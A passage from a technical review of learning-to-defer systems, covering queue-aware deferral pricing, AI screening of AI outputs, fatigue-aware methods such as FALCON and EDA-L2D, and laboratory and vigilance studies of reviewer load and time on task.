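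This rule can favour a post that doesn't look borderline. Suppose half the posts of one type do one unit of harm and the other half do one unit of good. The AI loses half a unit per post on average whether it keeps or removes them. In another type, 20% of posts do ten units of harm and 80% do five units of good. The AI should keep these, since they do two units of good on average, but it then loses an average of two units per post to the harmful ones. Reviewing a post of the second type saves four times as much, but a threshold on average harm would send the first type to reviewers.

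The reviewers' decisions also train the AI, which gets no labels for posts the reviewers never see. A backlog delays these labels, so deferring too many posts slows the AI's learning. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve one priority place in the queue for a post whose label would help with future decisions. In their model, congestion can make the AI less accurate but not the reviewers, who always recognise a harmful post.

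Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive the price of a place in the queue directly. Let s be the AI's risk score for a case and c_auto(s) the expected cost of errors if the AI decides it. Let c_h be the fee for a human review, and V(q) the expected future cost when q cases are with the reviewers. The best policy defers the case when

$$c_{\text{auto}}(s)\;\geq\;c_h+\big[V(q+1)-V(q)\big]$$

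The term in brackets is the price. It rises with the backlog, because an extra case adds more to the cost of delay when the queue is long. In the simulation, the fee is 2, and an AI error on a case with risk score s costs 50s² on average when the AI is working normally. If the price is zero, the system defers every case with a risk score of at least 0.2. If the backlog raises the price to 6, the threshold rises to 0.4.

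They also consider periods when the AI becomes less reliable. The system should then defer more cases, unless the extra congestion would do more harm than the errors that deferring them would prevent. If safety requires people to review seven cases a minute and the team can handle six, the backlog grows by 60 cases an hour under any such policy until the company hires more reviewers or accepts fewer cases.

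The simulation probably overstates the benefit of responding to the queue. The average cost was 58.37 with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with a policy that tracked the queue but not the AI's reliability, and 26.05 with the best policy, a 55% reduction from the fixed threshold. But under the fixed threshold, the five reviewers had an average of only 0.22 cases between them, waiting or under review, so they were idle more than 95% of the time. With the paper's distribution of risk scores, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would have deferred about 42% of cases and kept the reviewers busy about 70% of the time. (This assumes that each reviewer handles 1.2 cases a minute, for a total of six, although the paper gives the total as 7.5.) Most of the reported reduction may therefore come from using the reviewers at all.

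Wang and Rachev acknowledge that they treat human review as "perfect and constant", and they suggest modelling fatigue in future work. If accuracy fell with load, each case added to the queue would increase errors as well as delay, and the harm from each can be very different. When alerts can safely wait until tomorrow, delay does almost no harm, but an analyst who tries to clear them all today may still make more mistakes.

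### Reviewers who choose to check less

In an older line of theory, the person doing the work can respond to the queue. Wang, Debo and colleagues (2010) studied telephone medical advice centres, whose managers must balance accuracy against waiting times and staffing costs. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models a diagnostician who can run repeated imperfect tests on one patient while others wait. She should keep testing as long as her estimate of the chance of disease lies within a certain range, and under some conditions this range narrows as the queue grows. For example, she might test until she is 90% sure when nobody is waiting but stop at 70% when the waiting room is full. Her accuracy then falls as the queue grows, even though she is neither tired nor less skilled.

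People don't seem to balance accuracy against congestion very well. In the laboratory experiments in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped testing too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long. Their accuracy was lower and their congestion costs were higher than under the best policy.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply similar reasoning to people who check drafts produced by AI. The reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. She can then spend r hours checking it, and each hour removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If κ measures how effective her checking is, K is the cost of an error that escapes and θ is the price of an hour of her time, she should choose r to minimise

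$$\theta r+K\pi e^{-\kappa r}$$

The solution is to skip every draft with a risk below θ/(κK) and check each of the others until its risk falls to that level. If the value of her time doubles, so does the risk left in every draft she checks.

The price of reviewer time depends on the queue, which in turn depends on how much the reviewer checks. More checking makes other work wait longer, which raises the price and discourages checking, but missed errors return later as extra work for the same team. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for a price that is consistent with the queue it produces. They compare two workplaces where drafts arrive at the same rate but risky drafts are more common in the second. The price of reviewer time is 0.43 in the first and 1.32 in the second, and the chance of error above which a draft is checked is 10.6% in the first and 32.9% in the second. A draft with a 30% chance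 of error would get about 31 minutes of checking in the first workplace and none in the second. In this model, a riskier mix of drafts can make review less thorough even if the number of drafts doesn't increase.

The result is in effect a load curve, derived from a reviewer's choices instead of her limitations. A manager could therefore get more careful work by shortening the queue or penalizing missed errors more heavily, though neither change alone would restore a tired reviewer. However, Bartolucci and Vivo chose the formula for how checking reduces risk and did not fit it to real reviewers. If people respond to congestion as weakly as the laboratory participants did, the actual decline would be smaller than the model predicts.

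Their model also shows why average time per case is a poor guide to capacity. For a single team that can do one hour of work per hour, the average wait before work begins on a task is

$$W=\frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T^2]}{2\,(1-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T])}$$

where λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour and T is the time one task takes. Because T is squared, a few very long tasks can add a lot to the wait. In one example, tasks take an hour each when people do them alone, with little variation. With AI drafts the average falls to 51 minutes, but 15% of tasks come back for correction. If a task arrives every two hours, using AI increases the average wait from 33 to 42 minutes. At nine tasks every ten hours it reduces the wait from about five hours to three, because the team working alone is close to its limit. A deferral system might have a similar problem if the model takes the routine cases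 and leaves people with a smaller number of unpredictable ones.

### Screening work before people see it

A company can also shorten the queue by having a second AI system check the first one's work. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a workflow in which AI workers produce outputs, an AI judge can reject some of them, and a person has to approve the rest. Anything either the judge or the person rejects goes back to the AI workers. Whether screening helps depends on which part of the workflow is short of capacity.

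Suppose 30% of outputs are wrong, and the judge rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Of every 100 outputs, it passes 69, of which 63 are right. If people have time to review only 69 outputs, they get 63 usable ones with screening and about 48 without it. But if they have time to review all 100, screening reduces the usable outputs from 70 to 63, because the judge sends seven good ones back to be redone.

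Lin and Zhang find that the best policy goes through four stages as human capacity increases. When people are very scarce, the judge should screen everything. With somewhat more human capacity, the judge is fully occupied and the remaining outputs go straight to people. Once the AI workers are the bottleneck, the company should screen less even if the judge has spare capacity, because rework takes up the workers' capacity to produce new outputs. When people can review everything, the judge is no longer needed.

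The model assumes that human reviewers make no errors and work at a constant rate. In the example, screening leaves them fewer outputs to read but also reduces the share that are wrong from 30% to about 9%. The calculation assumes they catch all six remaining wrong outputs, however long the queue is and however rare errors become.

### When a cap can replace a load curve

A reviewer who gets more work than she has time for can leave some items unreviewed or spend less time on each. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, measures capacity in reviewer time, so the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time available. An analyst with 480 minutes who needs six minutes for each alert can review 80. If the system sends her 100, either 20 go unreviewed or she spends an average of 4.8 minutes on each. A hard limit describes the first outcome, and putting a value on her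 time helps to choose which 20 to leave out. Describing the second outcome requires a load curve, which gives the number of extra mistakes she makes at 4.8 minutes per alert.

The three approaches can produce the same decisions, as they did with 100 alerts. To see when their decisions differ, suppose the bank keeps its cap of 50 or its price of 19.8 percentage points on days with 50 or 300 alerts. The model's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100% each day, and the designer still believes that the analyst is always 95% accurate. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions, with the number of deferred alerts in brackets.

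| Alerts that day | Best policy, using the load curve | Cap of 50 | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.8 (32) | 43.6 (45) | 44.5 (25) |
| 100 | 86.4 (50) | 86.4 (50) | 86.4 (50) |
| 300 | 243.1 (79) | 240.6 (50) | 228.5 (151) |

The fixed deferral penalty does badly on the busy day. The system defers every alert on which the model is no more than 75.2% sure, and with 151 alerts to review, the analyst's accuracy drops to 65%. A penalty that rose with the backlog would prevent much of this. The cap limits her to 50 alerts, which is too few because the model is unsure about so many that day, but the loss is less than 1% of decisions. On the quiet day the cap has no effect. The system defers 45 alerts because the designer still assumes she is 95% accurate.

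The cap works better if the designer measures the reviewer's accuracy while she is working at the cap, which gives an estimate of 85% instead of 95%. On the quiet day, the system then defers 35 alerts and comes within 0.1 correct decisions of the best policy. Its decisions on the other two days don't change. In this example, a well-placed cap and an accuracy estimate from the same workload provide nearly all the benefit of knowing the load curve.

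A cap works even better if accuracy is steady up to some point and then falls sharply. Suppose the analyst is 95% accurate with up to 60 alerts, and each further alert lowers her accuracy on all of them by one percentage point. Sending her a 61st alert would lose about 0.6 correct decisions on the other 60 and gain at most 0.44 on the 61st, since the model is right at least half the time. The system should never send her more than 60, whatever the volume or mix of alerts that day.

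The cap has to be set at the right level, though. In the batch of 100 alerts, a cap of 90 would change nothing, because the standard rule already defers 90 and gets only 79 decisions right. A legal or contractual limit on workload may also be too high to help if it was set for reasons other than accuracy.

A cap on the number of cases also treats them as interchangeable. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification to one with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references. Naito proposes scoring each submission by features a computer can count, and capping the total score. This would account for some of the differences in difficulty that complicated the choice of cases in the last section, but nobody has yet tested whether the score predicts how demanding a submission is to review.

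Timing is harder to fix. A daily cap of 50 allows all 50 alerts to arrive in the last hour of a shift, and it resets each morning even if the analyst is still tired from the day before. A bank could set hourly caps to prevent the rush. To deal with lasting fatigue, it would have to lower the cap after heavy days, and to decide by how much, it would need to know how quickly its analysts tire and recover.

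## Simulations with reviewers who tire

In a simulation, researchers can choose how quickly a reviewer tires, which a bank would have to measure in its analysts. They can then check whether a deferral rule that accounts for fatigue makes better decisions. Zhang and colleagues simulate a reviewer who tires with each deferred case, while Mou and colleagues simulate one whose accuracy changes only with time. Both groups report that their rule beats rules that assume constant accuracy. Mou and colleagues' gains seem to come from tracking the reviewer's accuracy, although they depend heavily on how much it varies. Zhang and colleagues' gains probably come from something else.

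### Fatigue that grows with each deferred case

Zhang and colleagues call their method FALCON. In their simulator, a session is a sequence of 100 or 200 images, and a counter rises by one each time the system defers an image. The reviewer's chance of being right on the n-th deferred image is

$$w(n)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{n_1}\right)^2 & n\le n_1\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(n-n_2)}} & n>n_1\end{cases}$$

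The simulated reviewer's accuracy starts at w₀, rises until image n₁, and then declines towards w_base. The decline is half complete at image n₂, and k sets how steep it is. In one of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% by the tenth deferred image, falls to 85% by the 75th and levels off near 70%. The reviewer recovers only between sessions.

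Deferring an image now makes the reviewer slightly different for the next one, so Zhang and colleagues treat the whole session as a single decision problem. For each image, the system uses the image itself and the current count to choose between the model and the reviewer. It earns a point for every correct decision, and the share of images it defers has to stay within set limits. (The technical name is a constrained Markov decision process.)

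Seraj and colleagues solved a similar problem by working backwards from the last batch. Photographs vary too much for that, so FALCON uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network by trial and error. Over many simulated sessions, the network becomes more likely to repeat choices that turned out better than expected. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, keeps training stable by limiting how far the network can change in one update.

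Zhang and colleagues use two penalties to keep coverage near its target during training. For coverage of about 40%, they require the system to defer between 55% and 65% of the images. One penalty grows with each update while the system defers more than 65%, and the other grows when it defers less than 55%.

Each training session has a new simulated reviewer with randomly drawn abilities. On one dataset, the reviewer's accuracy starts between 70% and 90%, peaks between 80% and 100%, and eventually falls towards a minimum of 40% to 50%. FALCON's inputs don't include the reviewer's record of right and wrong answers, so it can't detect when a reviewer tires unusually slowly.

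### FALCON's results

Zhang and colleagues used four image datasets: everyday objects in 100 classes (Cifar100), slides of colon tissue (Chaoyang), photographs labelled by emotion (Flickr10K) and microscope images of collagen fibres (MiceBone). They compared FALCON with four other methods, including those of Madras and colleagues and of Mozannar and Sontag, at a range of coverage levels. The table gives the area under each method's accuracy-coverage curve, which amounts to its average accuracy over all coverage levels.

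| Dataset | FALCON | Best rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar100 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| Chaoyang | 84.1 | 83.2 | 0.9 |
| Flickr10K | 64.4 | 63.3 | 1.1 |
| MiceBone | 86.1 | 84.6 | 1.5 |

These differences are much larger than the variation between training runs, which was around 0.1 points for FALCON.

The experiments on Cifar100 also included three kinds of simulated reviewer. One stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, another declined slowly after a long warm-up, and the last fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images. When every method was trained for the kind of reviewer it would face, FALCON led the best rival by 0.8, 3.8 and 5.0 points respectively. Without that training (the "zero-shot" test), it led by 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points. FALCON also stayed ahead on Chaoyang when a curve from a study of mammogram reading replaced the invented one.

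To find out which part of FALCON was responsible, Zhang and colleagues gave the standard method an approximate count of deferrals and the same kind of memory for earlier images, but trained it in the usual way instead of by reinforcement learning. This version did better than the standard method when it deferred few images and worse when it deferred many. FALCON beat it at every coverage level, so reinforcement learning seems to have helped. The comparison doesn't measure how much the count helps, because both systems had some form of count and no version of FALCON went without one.

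### Equal numbers of deferrals

In this simulator the count should help very little, at least when every method defers the same number of images. Suppose the system must defer three of the six images in a session, and the reviewer is 95% accurate on the first image she receives, 90% on the second and 85% on the third. She can expect 2.70 correct answers whichever three she gets, regardless of their difficulty or when they appear in the session.

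The same is true of any fatigue curve that depends only on the count. If the system defers D images and q_i is the model's chance of being right on image i, the expected number of correct decisions is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{D}w(n)+\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}q_i$$

The first sum depends only on D. The system can improve only the second, by keeping the images on which the model is most likely to be right, and it would make the same choice if fatigue were ignored. Zhang and colleagues illustrate FALCON with a session in which the AI takes a hard image near the end because the reviewer is exhausted. With D fixed, this gains nothing, because the reviewer will have to decide some other image in the same exhausted state.

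Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, reached the corresponding result for chains of models, in which a small model passes some cases to a larger one. If the larger model is equally likely to err on every case, then deferring the cases on which the small model is least likely to be right gives the best possible accuracy at every deferral rate. FALCON's reviewer meets that condition because, at any given count, she is equally accurate on every image. The natural comparison is therefore with a simple cut-off on the classifier's confidence, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. FALCON might well beat such a cut-off, because a network's confidence only estimates its chance of being right. But that advantage would come from better identifying the images that the classifier gets wrong rather than from accounting for fatigue.

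The count can still help a little, because FALCON's limits apply to the average session and not to each one. Suppose a fixed cut-off defers half of all images. Some sessions of 200 contain more difficult images than others, so the number of deferrals typically varies between about 93 and 107. The reviewer is less accurate on the extra images in a heavy session than she would be on the missing ones in a light session. A system that kept count could even out the sessions. Even where a typical Cifar100 curve falls fastest, this would add only about 0.2 correct decisions per session, or 0.1 percentage points. With the steepest curve that Zhang and colleagues allow, it would add less than 0.2 points. (The warm-up gives the opposite incentive, to bunch deferrals into fewer sessions, but this matters only when the system defers very few images.)

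FALCON's average lead on Cifar100 is 3.0 points, so most of it must come from something else. One candidate is the penalty Zhang and colleagues used to hold the rivals to each coverage level. It comes from the same group's earlier paper, *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, the group trained one method for 20% coverage and again for 60%, then adjusted both versions to the same coverage. The two versions had quite different accuracies, which shows how much the training target can matter, though the experiment did not include fatigue.

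When the methods were trained for the reviewer they would face, FALCON's lead grew from 0.8 to 5.0 points as fatigue became more severe, which is harder to explain. Perhaps a tiring reviewer makes the rival methods harder to train. They learn from her answers over whole sessions but aren't told that a late mistake may be due to her fatigue and not the image, which could make their estimates of which images to defer less accurate. A plain confidence cut-off would avoid this problem because it doesn't need her answers. The paper also doesn't make clear whether, during testing, the rivals' reviewer tires only from the images they defer or from every image in the session, as she apparently does in their training data. If she tires from every image, the rivals had a less accurate reviewer than FALCON did, and the difference would be largest when fatigue is rapid.

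Zhang and colleagues report no benefit from dividing the work with the reviewer who stayed above 80%, which is another sign that the methods ranked images poorly. A classifier that is right on 65% of images overall is usually right on nearly all of those it is most confident about, so dividing the work should have helped somewhat. Running FALCON without the counter, and testing it against a confidence cut-off, would show how much of its lead has to do with fatigue.

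The reviewer's fatigue matters in this simulator when the designer can choose how many images to defer. With a curve that falls to 45%, the system should stop deferring long before the end of a 200-image session. But a comparison at equal coverage leaves out that choice, and averaging over all coverage levels gives the bad levels as much weight as the good ones.

### Accuracy that changes with the clock

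Mou and colleagues' method is called EDA-L2D, for "expert-drift-adapted learning to defer". The timing of deferrals affects how many cases their reviewer gets right, even when the number of deferrals is fixed. If her accuracy over six scans falls from 95% to 70% in steps of five points, she will average 2.70 correct answers on the first three scans but only 2.25 on the last three.

They built two versions. The simpler one learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, a neural network that carries information from one case to the next. One of its inputs is whether the reviewer was right on the last case she decided, even if the model has decided other cases since then.

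Mou and colleagues looked for drift in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each labelled 200 small photographs of things like aeroplanes, cats and ships. They compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with that on the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks. If every worker had a constant accuracy of 94.9%, the overall average, chance alone would produce about one drop this large, so most of the 18 drops are probably real. But these 18 are only 0.7% of the workers. For nearly everyone else, 200 easy images were too few to cause a large decline, if they caused any.

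Mou and colleagues based their simulated reviewer on three of the 18 annotators. Annotator 454, who had also failed the attention checks, was almost perfect for about 120 images before their accuracy collapsed. Annotator 1004 dropped to about 15% accuracy around the middle of the session and then recovered fully. Annotator 54 improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. They smoothed each record into a 50-step accuracy curve and trained the systems on sessions of 50 images. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. Its last row shows the gain when they replayed the annotators' real answers instead of simulated ones.

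| | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Separate rule for each step | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network, no record of the reviewer's results | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| Gain of recurrent network with real answers (95% interval) | 3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

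With simulated answers, both versions improved on the standard rule by 0.9 to 3.5 points. The gains were similar with real answers, although the interval for annotator 54 includes zero.

Mou and colleagues built each accuracy curve from the same 200 answers that they later replayed, so the system in effect had advance information about when annotator 1004 would lapse. The replay therefore doesn't show that a system could predict an annotator's next session from the last one. It does show that the gains survive when a person, unlike the simulated reviewer, finds some images harder than others.

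This also explains why withholding the reviewer's results reduced performance so little, by at most 0.36 points. The network had already learned when her accuracy would change, so her results added little information. In a real hospital, a radiologist's accuracy may drop at ten one day and at four the next, so her recent results would presumably matter more and the learned timetable less.

### How much drift it takes

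A change in a reviewer's accuracy changes the best deferral decision only if the reviewer goes from being better than the model on a case to being worse, or the reverse. Suppose the model is 88% sure of a diagnosis. If the radiologist's accuracy falls from 98% to 92% over the day, the system should defer the scan at any hour. If the radiologist's accuracy falls to 80%, the system should defer the scan in the morning but use the model's diagnosis in the afternoon. Mou and colleagues call this a temporal crossing.

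One can work out roughly how much the crossings are worth. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the model's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The best cut-off at time t is the reviewer's current accuracy, a_t. If the system uses a fixed cut-off c instead, a share 2|a_t − c| of the cases goes to the wrong decision-maker, at an average cost of |a_t − c|/2 each. The loss at time t is therefore

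$$2\,|a_t-c|\times\tfrac{1}{2}\,|a_t-c|=(a_t-c)^2$$

The best fixed cut-off is the reviewer's average accuracy, and its average loss equals the variance of her accuracy over the session. Halving the drift cuts the loss to a quarter. For a steady decline from 95% to 82%, as in the theory section, a perfectly timed rule would gain only 0.14 percentage points over the best fixed one.

For their simulations on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of decline over a working week from a study of tired radiology residents. They scaled it to run from 69.5% to 88.5%, the range of accuracy of individual radiologists on several findings. This drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they multiplied the variation within each day by six for general radiology and by three for the emergency department. In the general radiology version, the reviewer's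 accuracy then ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%.

With that reviewer, the system's average score rose from 0.792 under the standard rule to 0.837, and in the emergency-department version it rose from 0.774 to 0.807. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the system ranks a scan with a given finding above one without it. Mou and colleagues describe the exaggerated curves as a stress test and not as an estimate of how radiologists perform. By the formula above, widening an even spread of accuracies from 19 points to 50 would increase the possible gain about sevenfold, from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. The experiment shows that the method can track large swings in a reviewer's accuracy, but a hospital whose radiologists vary by only a few points should expect a much smaller benefit.

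They also tested the method on tweets containing hate speech, merely offensive language or neither, in sessions of ten. Here they invented the three simulated reviewers. The first reviewer's accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, and the second's improved with practice. The third's followed the warm-up-and-fatigue curve of Zhang and colleagues, but varied with position in the session instead of the number of deferred cases. The recurrent version gained 1.4 points with the first reviewer, 0.9 with the second and 1.3 with the third.

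In all these experiments, each method chose how many cases to defer. A rule that tracks the reviewer's accuracy can therefore gain by deferring more or fewer cases overall, as well as by moving deferrals to the hours when she is more accurate. Both gains come from allowing for her decline, but the results don't separate them, and a hospital with a fixed amount of radiologist time could count only on the gain from timing.

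### Recovery that the system doesn't observe

Mou and colleagues also changed the simulated annotators after training. When an annotator's accuracy dropped by an extra 15 points for five steps, the recurrent network's lead over the standard rule during those steps fell from 3.3 to 2.4 points for annotator 454 and from 2.2 to 0.7 for annotator 1004. For annotator 54, it nearly disappeared. The record of recent results was more useful here, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points. When they extended the sessions from 50 steps to 60, the recurrent network sometimes did worse than the standard rule, by as much as 1.6 points. The simpler version, which kept using its step-50 rule for the extra steps, stayed ahead throughout.

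An unexpected recovery is harder for the system to handle than an unexpected decline. The system can learn whether the reviewer is right only on cases it defers, and only if someone later establishes the correct answer. When she starts making mistakes, it sends her fewer cases and so gets less information about her. Suppose a radiologist misreads two scans just before lunch and the system then stops deferring. She comes back rested, but her most recent recorded result will still be an error until the system defers another scan. The system will start deferring again if its learned timetable includes a recovery after lunch, but it may not if she recovers at an unusual time.

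Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to check on the reviewer, and point to a method that does something similar. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) consider a stream of cases in which the available experts and their reliability can change. For a small share of cases, the system picks at random among all the possible answers and available experts. They prove that, as the number of cases grows, the system's average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule from a certain class.

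A hospital would want the system to explore only by deferring cases. With a yes-or-no diagnosis and one radiologist, the system can answer yes, answer no, or defer to her. If it explores on 6% of cases by choosing among these options with equal probability, 2% of cases go to her as a check, but in another 2% the system gives the diagnosis it estimated to be less likely.

Even then, the checks would accumulate slowly. At 2% of 200 scans a day, the radiologist would get about four. If she is right 95% of the time when rested and 80% when tired, she would get all four right on 81% of rested days and 41% of tired days. Most recoveries would be over before the system had enough results to detect them. More frequent checks would detect recovery sooner but would lead to more errors whenever she was still tired.

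The proof by Dang and colleagues also requires changes in a reviewer's reliability to be independent of the system's random choices. She can tire as time passes or because of something outside the system, but not because of the cases the system sends her, since each check would then slightly change the reliability it was meant to measure.

Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could also use such a record to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using it only for deferral decisions. They also point out that people check fewer of the model's decisions when the system rates the reviewer as unreliable, so the reviewer should still be able to override the system.

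### Which assumption fits a real reviewer

FALCON and EDA-L2D would treat a radiologist differently late in her shift if the model had handled most of the day's scans. FALCON would treat her as fresh because its count of her cases would be low. EDA-L2D would treat her as tired because of the hour, unless her recent results suggested otherwise. Neither group tested its method on the other kind of reviewer, so we don't know how much harm choosing the wrong method would do.

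The CIFAR-10H records can't show whether reviewers tire as they label more cases or as time passes, because the annotators labelled every image in their sessions. Real reviewers may also tire in both ways. A network could take both the number of cases and the time as inputs if its training data included days with different numbers of deferred cases.

Both groups acknowledge that they simulated their reviewers and that results might differ in real deployments. At any given moment, their simulated reviewers are equally accurate on easy and difficult cases. Real reviewers may do worse on images that are hard for the model, and the replay of real answers gives weak evidence of this. With the standard rule, accuracy was about 2.5 points lower than in the simulation for annotators 454 and 1004 but higher for annotator 54, and 200 answers per annotator are too few to establish a pattern.

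Neither simulator makes difficult cases more tiring than easy ones, a limitation that both papers mention. If difficult cases were more tiring, the result about equal numbers of deferrals would no longer hold, because the choice of which scans to defer would affect the radiologist's accuracy on the rest of her queue. The same happens in the theory section's example, where cases take different amounts of time.

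## Laboratory experiments on load and time on task

One team has measured a load curve in the laboratory and tested a deferral rule built on it. Most other experiments varied time on task rather than load, using either volunteers who watched for rare signals or radiologists who read sets of test images.

### Sorting objects on a radar screen

Kaza and colleagues asked volunteers to watch a simulated radar screen and label every moving object as hostile or non-hostile within two minutes. They wanted to estimate the two curves behind their referral index, which are hits and false alarms at each load. Volunteers clicked on an object to see its speed, altitude, weapons and other details, then used a decision tree to label it. Someone who follows the tree without mistakes catches 87% of hostile objects and mislabels 4.6% of non-hostile objects as hostile.

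In the first experiment, 28 people each completed 24 rounds. A round had 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, with six rounds at each load in random order. The design isolates the effect of load from the effects of difficulty and fatigue. Every object took four or five steps of the tree, whatever the size of the batch, and participants could rest between rounds.

But much of the measured decline came from unfinished work. When time ran out, the system labelled the remaining objects at random, and these labels counted towards the participant's accuracy. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model came within ten percentage points of the measured rates. In this model, a person spends 12 seconds on each object, so she finishes ten in a round and the system labels the rest at random, but time pressure doesn't make her less accurate on the objects she finishes.

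The table shows the results the model implies. Each cell gives the share of hostile objects caught, then the share of other objects wrongly flagged. The last column is for the case where the automation labels the leftover objects with its average accuracy from the second experiment (81% caught, 18% wrongly flagged).

| Objects in the round | Finished | Leftovers labelled at random | Leftovers labelled by the automation |
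|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 9 | All | 87%, 5% | 87%, 5% |
| 12 | 10 | 81%, 12% | 86%, 7% |
| 15 | 10 | 75%, 20% | 85%, 9% |

Kaza and colleagues gave unfinished objects random labels for convenience, and note that other systems could handle them differently. If those objects get the automation's labels instead, most of the decline disappears, although the automation would probably be less accurate than its average on the objects it referred. On this reading, the experiment measured a capacity limit of about ten objects rather than a loss of accuracy. But this doesn't rule out rushing, because an error of ten points is nearly as large as the 12-point fall in hostile objects caught. Accuracy on only the finished objects would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report it.

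The curve also leaves out the slowest people. Kaza and colleagues excluded ten of the 28 participants for finishing less than 55% of their objects, or fewer than six per round. An employer would have to include such people in its load curve, and they would probably reach their limit much sooner.

The second experiment compared two referral policies, with 14 valid participants out of 15. The automation processed batches of 30 objects and referred some to the participant. The "blind" policy always referred seven objects at random. The optimal policy picked objects by their referral index and rarely referred more than nine. Each participant completed 12 rounds under each policy, in random order. The penalty was 12 for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm.

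The optimal policy had lower costs, with a paired t-statistic of 25.61 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). This value shows how consistent the advantage was, not how large. With 14 people, it means that the average saving was nearly seven times the standard deviation of the savings between participants. Such consistency is less surprising than it looks, because the automation usually decided at least 21 of the 30 objects, and that part of the cost didn't depend on the participant at all. (A second test, described as a worst-case comparison, gave t = 4.99. As printed, it adds a standard deviation to the blind policy's cost and subtracts one from the optimal policy's, which favours the optimal policy.)

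Both policies used the load curve, so the experiment, like the group's simulations, shows the value of choosing the right objects but not of modelling load. Most rounds also had fewer than ten objects, where the simple model has no decline.

Measuring how much a designer loses by ignoring load would require comparing the optimal policy with a third policy, one that used the index but assumed a constant hit rate of 87% and a constant false-alarm rate of 4.6%. With these costs, the third policy would refer every object whose probability of being hostile was between about 3% and 83%. Each batch of 30 had five objects from each of six branches of the automation's decision tree. If three branches fell in that range, the participant would get at least 15 objects.

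### Watching for rare signals

Unlike the radar study, vigilance experiments use long watches and usually a fixed pace. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer jump around a clock face and report an occasional double jump. They detected fewer double jumps after the first half hour, a decline now called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to concentrate had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

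People who watch for longer usually also see more events, so most of these experiments can't separate decline caused by load from decline caused by time on task. Raja Parasuraman separated the two in the late 1970s by having participants listen for 45 minutes to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual, which required them to remember the usual loudness.

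Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests that people set a stricter threshold as time passed, whatever the pace. But d′, a measure of discrimination, fell only in the group that had to remember the loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute. A lighter load might therefore have protected discrimination without stopping the change in threshold. The faster pace also left less time for each sound, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra loss came from accumulated work or from rushing.

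Later studies found a loss of discrimination in many more tasks. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 138 conditions from 42 studies. Between the first and last periods of a watch, d′ or a similar measure fell by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. The average drop was 0.47 in the 30 fast-paced conditions where people judged letters, digits or other symbols and could see everything they needed at once. Those tasks are closer to a fraud analyst's work than listening for a slightly louder tone is.

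Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that such losses might reflect a stricter threshold for reporting a target, since many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. They asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and gave one group other animal names as lures to provoke more false alarms. Discrimination seemed to decline when they analysed all the words, but not when they compared only the targets with the lures.

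A replication, *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), only partly supported this. The result held with corrected measures of discrimination but not with traditional ones. The apparent cause of the decrement can therefore depend on which measure researchers use.

### Separating lapses from other causes

McCarley and Yamani (2021) addressed this problem by varying the strength of the signals. At each stage of a watch, one can plot the chance that a person reports a signal against the strength s of what she is shown. The result is roughly an S-shaped curve:

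$$P(\text{reports a signal}\mid s)=g+(1-g-\ell)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-c)/w}}$$

Here c is her threshold, and w is larger when she discriminates poorly. The lapse rate ℓ is how often she misses even an obvious signal, and the guess rate g is how often she reports a signal when there is plainly none. A stricter threshold moves the curve to the right, poorer discrimination flattens it, and lapses lower its top.

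The table uses invented numbers to show why strong signals are so informative. The fresh observer has c = 5 and w = 1 and never lapses or guesses. Each of the other rows changes one parameter, raising c to 6, w to 2, or ℓ to 20%. The three columns give the chance that she reports a signal at strengths of 3, 6 and 15.

| Observer | No signal | Faint signal | Obvious signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 12% | 73% | 100% |
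| Stricter threshold | 5% | 50% | 100% |
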